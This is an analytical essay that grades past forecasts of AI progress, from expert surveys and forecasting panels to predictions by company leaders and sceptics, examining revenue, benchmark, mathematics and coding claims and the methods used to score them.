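The largest miss was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Using December revenue would have made it about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given almost $22 billion from the December figure, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, while many respondents expected it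 to double or triple.

### AI Impacts and its 32 milestones

AI Impacts asked about a wider range of abilities. In 2016 it emailed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences and asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. About a fifth of the researchers, 352 people, replied. In 2022 it put the same questions to the same kind of researcher, and about 740 answered, only 45 of whom had taken part before.

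In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer Alexander graded both survey rounds and reached opposite verdicts. He compared each outcome with the year by which respondents thought the milestone was as likely as not. For the 2016 survey, he counted six milestones that came later than predicted or hadn't come yet, and six that came earlier. Only the video game Angry Birds fell outside the experts' 90% range, because they had expected AI to master it by then. They had predicted that AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it could. He concluded that their view of overall progress was "just right".

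His table supports a less flattering description. By the 2016 medians, 11 of the 32 milestones should have arrived by 2023, and 11 did arrive. But only five milestones are on both lists. Someone who picked 11 milestones at random would get about four of them right. The experts had the pace right and very little idea of the order. They expected AI to beat people at StarCraft, fold laundry and handle telephone banking before it could write simple Python programs or explain its moves in a game. (Two of the 11 arrivals, transcribing speech and building a scene from video, count as achieved in the table for 2016 but as still open in the one for 2022, so even the total is debatable.)

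The 2022 respondents looked far less accurate. AI had reached nine milestones by June 2023, all earlier than the median forecast, and the experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some milestones had been reached before the survey began. For example, an AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. A question about something that has already happened may confuse people, but ChatGPT reached five other milestones about three months after the survey closed, and the respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

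#### Why did the second survey do so much worse?

Respondents in 2022 had seen six more years of AI progress than those in 2016, so one would expect their forecasts to be better. Alexander suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If a hard but feasible task always feels about six years away, someone asked in 2016 will say 2022 and someone asked in 2022 will say 2028. If AI first does the task in 2023, the first person is off by one year and the second by five, although both used the same method.

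The dates fit this explanation fairly well. If experts had stuck to their predictions, the dates would not have moved between the surveys. If they had always placed milestones the same number of years away, the dates would have moved by six years. The median shift was three years. Of the 32 medians in the 2016 survey, 15 were exactly ten years away, so those milestones fall due at the end of 2026.

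Grading in June 2023 also made the contrast look sharper than it was. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so the tally of nine early and none late could not have included a late milestone, however good or bad the forecasts were. The eight surprises outside the 90% range are better evidence, although several of them shared a single cause, ChatGPT.

Alexander's verdict that the 2016 survey was "just right" would also be hard to defend now. Respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. When he graded the survey in 2023, AI had not yet done this, so the forecast counted neither for nor against them. AI did it by 2026, forty years early.

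#### Small changes in wording, large changes in date

The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was the largest and drew its respondents from six publication venues. It counted a milestone as feasible when one of the best-resourced AI labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Each person answered questions about only four of 39 tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

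ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but forecasts for specific tasks hardly changed. Across the 32 repeated tasks, the 50% date moved earlier by an average of one year, though for 11 of them it moved later. Forecasts for human-level AI changed much more.

| 50% date in the survey of | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
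| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Anyone who grades these surveys has to choose between the two rows. The dates are about 70 years apart in the 2023 survey, though they should be similar because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The questions differ slightly; for instance, only those about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Still, respondents probably had no settled view and formed one in response to the wording. If human-level AI arrives in the 2040s, a grader could judge the same survey accurate or inaccurate depending on which row they use.

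Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about AI. If so, the slow forecasts for many milestones are more surprising, since the average researcher presumably expected even slower progress.

### The famous unsolved problem

The 2023 survey also asked when AI could take a list of long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems. Respondents put the 50% date 27 years ahead, around 2050, later than for any other task on the survey's list. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers as about 2054. The expected date was therefore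 about four years later after a year of rapid progress, although the two figures may not have been calculated in the same way.

AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026) describes how OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work on the remaining Millennium problems in early September. When nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about fluids, OpenAI moved the others to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a team of roughly 10,000 had proved that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours checking the proof line by line in the proof-checking language Lean.

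A strict grader might question whether this happened "without more input from humans", since people chose the problems and decided where to send the agents. However, the published account mentions no mathematical hints. The Riemann hypothesis is a less clear case. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, solved it on 20 November while working with the company's internal Claude models. Because this was a collaboration, it wouldn't meet the survey's wording without further evidence about who did what.

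If 2054 is taken as the forecast, the experts were about 28 years too late. The error is slightly larger under AI Impacts' definition, by which a milestone is feasible once a leading lab could reach it within a year. OpenAI reached this one in September 2026, so it arguably became feasible in late 2025, less than a year after the researchers had put it three decades away.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

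The Forecasting Research Institute has polled the same people repeatedly since June 2025, so it can find out who was right and then see what those people believe about other questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group, known as LEAP. Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The institute also polls 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

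People in the AI industry did not predict much faster progress than economists did. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, only 32 (8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with events up to autumn 2026. The FrontierMath and revenue outcomes come from Todd.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
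|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% (experts), 50% (public) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
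| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All four forecasts look too slow, but the evidence behind them differs in strength.

The panel made its FrontierMath forecast before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, and errors in the original version may have put even 75% out of reach. The score of 94% is almost certainly from the corrected version, so the 19-point gap between the two figures comes from comparing different tests. Still, AI clearly became very good at these problems years before the panel expected.

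The programming result is based on very few problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the latest set of problems, already matching the experts' forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the question counts the best of many models, which makes a lucky score more likely. The reader also noted that four earlier models had each solved just one problem, but three different problems between them. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would make luck a much less likely explanation.

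The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered the time-horizon question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, predicting the gain over roughly eight months. Within three weeks of the survey opening, METR had measured most of the predicted gain. It published its figure three days before the survey closed, so a few late respondents may have seen it. The forecasts can't be given a final grade until the end of December.

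Experts in LEAP also forecast the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median forecast was 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. The question has since resolved yes, which gives the median forecast a Brier score of 0.16, the most confident quarter less than 0.04 and the most doubtful quarter more than 0.49. The early resolution favours the high forecasts. The scores also don't reflect the main surprise, which was the date, because someone who expected the solution in 2039 gets the same credit as someone who expected it in 2026.

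#### Todd's review of the forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with events in October 2026. He concluded that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it by more.

He was harder on himself than many forecasters are. Of the formal forecasts he checked, three were within his range and two were much too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, and it passed that score a year early. He predicted 23% on the programming benchmark for the same date. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by December 2027, a forecast that now has a Brier score of 0.86. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine hours, seemed on track.

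Todd's review is one-sided in the same way as the check of the 2022 survey. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so in October a grader can already prove that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but can't yet prove that it was too high. Todd's most optimistic forecast was that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year. He suspects that this was too high, but he can't count it as a miss until the year is over.

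Superforecasters may also be changing their minds faster than experts. In 2022 they expected much less from AI than experts did. By spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. A ranking based on forecasts from 2022 or 2025 may therefore be an outdated guide to whom to trust now.

### What does "23%" mean?

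LEAP's most quoted early result was initially misdescribed. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer, and a 28% chance of a "slow" scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched reality.

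A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose that Clara thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. The average share she expects is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%

So she could answer about 22% while believing that rapid progress is quite unlikely. Her best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the squared error, she should give the average, 21.5%. If it is the absolute error, she should give 15%, because that is the share she thinks most likely. Few people work this out during a survey, and at least one panelist later said he had misread the question.

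The institute chose the unusual design of scoring forecasts against a panel vote because people will probably disagree in 2030 about whether progress was "rapid", and a vote gives a definite result. Its researchers also trust the panel's collective view more than any one member's opinion. Critics accepted that some questions need a vote but wanted the institute to ask directly for a probability too. They also objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious, since it included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher.

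After the criticism, the institute corrected its report. *Introducing LEAP* now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description but can't recover what each respondent meant, so it would be a mistake to treat the 23% as a probability or give it a Brier score. The institute's later question about AGI also relies on a vote but avoids this problem, because a majority either forms or doesn't.

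### Why were most forecasts too slow?

Some of the errors came from how people extended trends. Todd admits he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Many benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat near the top. Suppose that each year multiplies the odds of solving a problem by the same factor, and that the score rises from 2% to 10% in the first year. The next three scores will be 38%, 77% and 95%. Someone who adds eight points a year will predict 18%, 26% and 34%.

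Forecasters who know about the curve can still be wrong. The AI Digest respondents applied it to SWE-bench and predicted a score near the top, but progress slowed earlier than they expected.

Forecasters also had to decide whether a recent acceleration would last. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 was a new trend or a temporary burst. He often chose a number halfway between the two possibilities, which is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty. The faster trend continued, so all his forecasts that relied on this compromise were too low. Because these errors share a cause, they are better counted as one mistake than as several.

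Outdated starting figures caused problems in more than one survey. Besides the revenue figure, AI Digest at first showed its respondents a SWE-bench score from before o3. LEAP told its panel that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the same research put the share for November 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. According to Todd, most forecasters expected about 4% at the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Relative to the revised midpoint, they had predicted no growth, which was probably not what they meant.

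Long-range dates can also swing with the mood of the moment. Alexander recounts that the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus for one fairly easy definition of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason and fell sharply in 2022, when Google published a model that mainly confirmed known trends. He also cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat a simple statistical rule in both groups, but the advantage was about 30% smaller for AI. Either AI is harder to predict or Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

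### Where did forecasters expect too much?

Researchers in AI Impacts' first survey expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and AI to beat the best players of StarCraft and Angry Birds by 2020. By Alexander's grading, none of this had happened by mid-2023. The laundry forecast may have failed because the task requires a capable robot body as well as capable software. The Angry Birds miss is harder to explain, and he notes that the 2022 respondents again chose the game as the milestone AI would reach soonest.

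AI Digest's respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number. A few predicted more than 5% because they expected AI to cause visible job losses.

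Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on national output or employment by 2026, and Todd thinks they were right. A forecaster who predicted very fast progress on every question would have done well on mathematics but badly on the economy.

### How far does the choice of benchmarks drive the result?

By a rough count, the errors in the benchmark forecasts lean strongly in one direction. The count excludes the 2026 time horizon forecast, which has not yet resolved.

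| Source | Too slow | Close | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, first year | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Digest | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LEAP | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The fifteen results provide less evidence than fifteen independent results would, because MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath each appear twice and a model that improves on one of these tests usually improves on the others. Epoch AI suggests that its five benchmarks may partly reflect a single underlying ability.

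The questions also cover only a narrow part of what AI might do. Nearly all concern mathematics, programming or written questions, where a computer can check the answer. AI companies can train directly on tasks of this kind, and some treat particular benchmarks as targets. Organisers also tend to choose tests on which current systems do badly, since a test that AI has nearly mastered makes a dull question. Scores on the chosen tests therefore have much more room to rise than to fall. The benchmark for distorted pictures measured an ability that didn't automatically improve as models got larger, and forecasters were too optimistic about it.

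AI Impacts' list of milestones is a useful comparison because it includes physical work and games as well as text and code. The experts surveyed in 2016 were about right about how much progress AI would make on that list by 2023. If tournament organisers had asked about physical tasks, such as laundry and Lego, as often as they asked about mathematics, the record would probably look more balanced.

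Selection can't explain all of the error, though. Forecasters underestimated revenue in both 2025 and 2026, and companies can't raise revenue just by training models on questions similar to a benchmark's. AI Impacts also put the unsolved mathematics problem on its list years before anyone knew that AI would solve one, and respondents thought it the most distant of the 39 tasks. But it is still the most dramatic result on the list, so choosing it afterwards exaggerates the experts' error. A fairer test would grade all 39 tasks on the same day, including the electrical wiring of a new house, which respondents expected a machine to manage by about 2040.

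## Have company leaders, prominent scientists and sceptics been right?

Two recent checks of individuals' claims about AI reached very different conclusions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public list of predictions with verdicts, counts one hit among five settled forecasts. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Both can be right, because the ledger's verdicts depend on whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd looked at how late it was. The result also depends on which claims a grader picks and how closely the grader keeps to the original wording.

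### Chess champions and radiologists

Overconfident claims about AI are almost as old as the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

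The chess prediction came true 29 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem is harder to date because they didn't define "important". A computer program solved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem, in 1996. If that counts, the theorem came 28 years late, but if only a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes counts, it came 58 years late.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts his prediction as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 and there is still a shortage.

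Those figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they don't test his prediction, which was about who reads scans better. The ledger instead judges it by whether demand for radiologists fell. Separate checks by two language models supported the verdict, but they can't show that this criterion fits the claim. In the recorded talk, Hinton also said it might take ten years. The ledger's quotation omits this, although it would move the deadline to late 2026.

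### When did AI write 90% of the code?

The best-documented recent claim comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The "may" makes the second prediction impossible to refute, but the first had a deadline of September 2025.

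He didn't say whose code he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a review by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, charitably took him to mean Anthropic's own. The table uses that reading.

| Date | Months after the claim | AI's share of Anthropic's code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | – | Low single digits | Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* |
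| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% of merged code | Redwood Research |
| May 2026 | 14 | Over 80% of merged lines | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | 18 | Over 90% of contributions | Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) |

Merged code is code that programmers have added to the company's shared codebase. By that measure, the claim was false at its deadline and came true about a year late. It was also bold, since the share had been close to zero shortly before he made it.

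The verdict changes if Amodei's claim is read differently. Counting small scripts that are run once and thrown away, Redwood Research thought AI's share in October 2025 was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. If Amodei meant all professional software, the claim was still far from true in spring 2026, when AI Prophecy Index (2025), another public ledger, put AI's share of production code at 27% to 41%. Some programmers reached 90% earlier in their own work. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI wrote all of his code, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

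Amodei graded himself generously. In autumn 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether this meant all the company's code, he replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research was more concerned about his grading than about the missed prediction, and asked Anthropic to publish an official figure with a definition. The September 2026 figure deserves more trust than a remark in an interview because it comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, where false statements can have legal consequences.

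The review also translated the claim into a probability, reading "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six. Amodei would then have given a 35% chance to the actual outcome, that the claim would not come true within six months. The reviewer claimed a little over one bit of credit against him, which means the reviewer gave that outcome slightly more than twice as much probability, or over 70%. The reviewer's own estimate was 9 to 15 months, which was much closer, though probably still a little early.

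Even if correct, the 90% figure is weak evidence of productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. According to Europa Press, the average had risen to more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter, which does not show that each engineer did 45 times as much useful work.

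### Agents at work and AI smarter than anyone

In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps without supervision. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) kept the "may" when quoting the sentence, but AI Forecast Ledger drops it, listing the claim as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025" and grading it as a miss.

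Newport also judged, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, that the prediction had failed. OpenAI's product chief had given examples such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms, but the agents companies released for such work were poor. One spent fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Newport accepts that programming was an exception, and it's a large one. Altman wrote only of the "first" agents. If AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code by October 2025, agents had arguably changed the output of at least one company. A strict grader would call Altman's sentence unfalsifiable because of the "may", a lenient one would call it correct, and one who went by what most readers expected would call it wrong. The last verdict seems the most useful to readers, but it is based on the impression Altman gave, not his exact words.

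Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor graded this "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts with verdicts. She added that the prediction is hard to evaluate because an AI system can be brilliant at one task and bad at an easier one.

In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure". This claim was bolder than his earlier one, and its final deadline was a year later. Someone who repeats a one-year forecast every year will be right once if the event ever happens, so a grader should count every version, not just the last.

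### Mathematics and the sceptics

The former Google chief Eric Schmidt made the boldest claim that held up. In 2025 (in July, according to Todd), he said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would likely emerge within a year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy", but Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw what happened.

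Schmidt didn't define "world-class", so nobody can say exactly when AI qualified. But OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Schmidt's deadline was at worst about two months too early, and Marcus's dismissal looks much less accurate.

Marcus did better with a claim that had a number and a date. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks listed in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor graded this correct and thought AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, which tests reading comprehension.

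Claims that AI progress had stopped or would soon stop have a poor record. In 2022 Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". According to METR estimates that Anthropic cites, the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's best model then rose about 180-fold in two years, from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that.

A sceptic could reply that the obstacle to progress was real but companies found a way around it. In the CFR conversation, Amodei said that a year or two earlier he had considered a shortage of training data a very plausible obstacle. Since then, he said, the need for new data had been reduced by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length and are then trained on their own reasoning. So it may have been reasonable to predict that one method would stop yielding much improvement, but the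 prediction that AI's abilities would level off was wrong.

The sceptics' best prediction was that the economy would change slowly, as Todd confirmed. The change may be slow partly because people misjudge how much AI helps them. AI Prophecy Index cites a July 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks. AI tools made them 19% slower, although they believed they had been about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown itself is probably out of date.

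Sceptics don't deserve much special credit for this prediction, since most forecasters made it too. It is also the "no change" baseline, which is right in most years. Marcus went further when he told Newport that the technology behind agents would never deliver what companies had promised. That claim could be proved false, but it can't be confirmed because it has no end date.

### Deadline or delay?

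The table puts the main claims side by side, with the delay as of early December 2026.

| Claim | Deadline | Situation at the deadline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1968 | No | 29 years |
| Deep learning does better than radiologists (Hinton) | 2021 | Radiologists in demand, but this doesn't settle the claim | Unclear |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | September 2025 | About half at Anthropic | About 12 months at Anthropic |
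| First agents join the workforce (Altman) | End of 2025 | Mainly in programming | None, or 11 months so far |
| AI smarter than any single human (Musk) | End of 2025 | Mostly false | At least 11 months so far, if a test can be agreed |
| World-class AI mathematicians (Schmidt) | About July 2026 | Debatable | About two months at most |

The claims have a poor record of meeting their deadlines, but the recent ones about programming and mathematics were late by a year or less.

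The two methods can rank forecasters in opposite orders. Taylor lists a 2024 forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey had a median date of about 2054, and one who gave 2025 a 1% chance would score an almost perfect 0.0001. But AI solved a Millennium problem about nine months after McLau's deadline and 28 years before the researchers' median date, so his forecast was far more useful to someone who had to plan for 2026.

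The length of a delay can also mislead unless it is compared with the length of the forecast. Amodei's claim was only twelve months late, which fits Todd's description of leaders as slightly too optimistic. But it took 18 months, three times his upper limit of six. By the measure the AI 2027 forecasters used for their own scenario, progress ran at a third of the predicted pace.

Whether his lateness is measured in months or as a multiple of the time he predicted matters for his longer forecasts. In the same CFR conversation, he was 70% to 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two to four years, or 2027 to 2029. That becomes 2028 to 2030 if his forecasts tend to run a year late, and 2031 to 2037 if events tend to take three times as long as he says. One resolved claim is too little evidence to tell which correction is right.

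Graders can also measure a delay only after the event has happened, so an average delay leaves out claims that never come true and makes forecasters look more accurate than they were. Todd's rule of six to 18 months is a reasonable summary of recent claims about programming and mathematics, but it doesn't show which claims will take decades.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were much like newer ones. This fits Alexander's suspicion that respondents to the AI Impacts surveys chose a number of years that sounded reasonable.

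Armstrong and Sotala's collection included only statements that people had found, so it probably favours bold and quotable ones. They also had to use some judgement to reduce each statement to a single date. Since human-level AI hadn't arrived, they could show that the forecasts disagreed but couldn't measure the error in those whose dates hadn't yet passed. The collection ends before deep learning became dominant in the field, so it is better evidence about the habits of forecasters than about the prospects of current systems.

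AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026) takes 18 predictions from a 2024 essay by Amodei, such as a 95% fall in cancer deaths, and scores how far the world has moved towards each on a scale from 0 to 100. It does not use deadlines or delays. Each week, an AI model checks the news against fixed rules, and no score may move by more than three points at a time. The average was 18% on 30 November 2026.

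That average doesn't measure how accurate Amodei's predictions have been. The essay's timetable for medicine, for example, starts only once powerful AI exists, so the average can't show whether events are ahead of it or behind. The score for infectious disease fell by two points in November because the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status, which is hardly evidence about what AI will be able to cure.

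### Who chooses the claims?

AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions. These tend to be bold, and bold predictions with short deadlines often fail. Suppose a company leader makes 40 checkable claims and 30 come true. If journalists repeat all ten misses but only three of the hits, a ledger that relies on news stories will show a success rate of 23% when the real one is 75%.

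The ledger has another weakness in its one hit, which credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The entry comes from his bet with another researcher, and the odds they discussed imply that Yudkowsky gave a gold only about a one-in-six chance. He deserves credit for giving it a higher chance than the other researcher did, but he didn't predict that it would happen.

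Five verdicts are also a very small sample. Even if half of all such claims came true, at most one of five independent claims would be correct about 19% of the time. Six more of the ledger's forecasts remain open, including statements by the leading AI scientists Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis that human-level AI is five to ten years or more away. Claims with short deadlines can be graded sooner, so the more cautious forecasters will be missing from the tally for years.

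Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. She calls her list a convenience sample and warns that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future.

Unremarkable predictions that come true are easy to overlook. Her list includes a 2025 prediction by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. This came true months early as measured by METR's 50% time horizon, but was wrong as measured by the 80% horizon, which was still far shorter. Schrittwieser's prediction is at least as informative as Musk's, but it isn't among the ledger's eleven forecasts.

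Forecasters also choose which of their past predictions to mention. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 his group had predicted that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both things happened. But the audience had only his recollection of the forecast, and he had no reason to bring up predictions that failed.

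When someone revises a forecast, a grader should also score the original. AI Prophecy Index records that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January 2026 that AI's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. Revising was sensible, but the first forecast shows how well she could predict a year ahead. Graders may not be able to reach a clear verdict on either forecast, because both are above METR's limit for reliable measurements.

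### One essay, several verdicts

Graders can disagree even about the same text. In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the long essay "Situational Awareness", which predicted AGI by 2027, enormous investment and a government-run AI project. One outside reviewer graded eight of its main predictions in mid-2026 and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. AI Prophecy Index tracks 22 predictions by Aschenbrenner and uses AI to help grade them.

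AI Prophecy Index and the outside reviewer differ most clearly on Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction. He expected large technology companies to earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. AI Prophecy Index calls this confirmed because the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon together bring in over $270 billion. But much of that revenue comes from renting out ordinary computing and storage that has nothing to do with AI. The outside reviewer counted only AI revenue, found at most about $60 billion, and judged the prediction to be well behind.

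That second verdict was out of date within months too. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Someone who counts AI start-ups as large technology companies could therefore say that Aschenbrenner was almost exactly on time. The three verdicts are based on different definitions of AI revenue and different dates, so they can differ even if all the figures are correct.

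The claim that total AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by about 2027 also looks better under a broad definition. AI Prophecy Index counts it as confirmed based on an estimate of $1.5 trillion for 2025, which includes software and services. The largest cloud companies' capital spending was only about $413 billion that year, though their plans for 2026 exceeded $700 billion. By this narrower measure, the prediction is on course but hasn't come true.

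The only prediction the reviewer graded as clearly wrong was that open-source AI would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best freely downloadable models were only about three to six months behind. A commenter objected that the very best models were still proprietary, so the prediction was wrong but not clearly wrong. The reviewer replied that "open source will fade" and "secret methods give a lasting lead" are separate claims, and that only the first had plainly failed. The reviewer promised to reconsider the verdict if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

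## How accurate have claims about AI risks been?

The record on AI risks is much thinner than the one on capabilities, and it includes both overestimates and underestimates. Many people expected fake videos to disrupt the 2024 elections, but the videos did far less damage than feared. A year later, forecasters saw only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help with biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised it. For the largest risks, such as humanity losing control of AI, there is still almost nothing to grade.

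### Why are risk claims harder to grade?

Serious risks usually have low probabilities, so a long period without a catastrophe is compatible with very different forecasts. Suppose one analyst gives an AI catastrophe a 3% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the second analyst by only 1.3 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about a century without one, and AI would be very different by then. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody would survive it to grade the forecasts.

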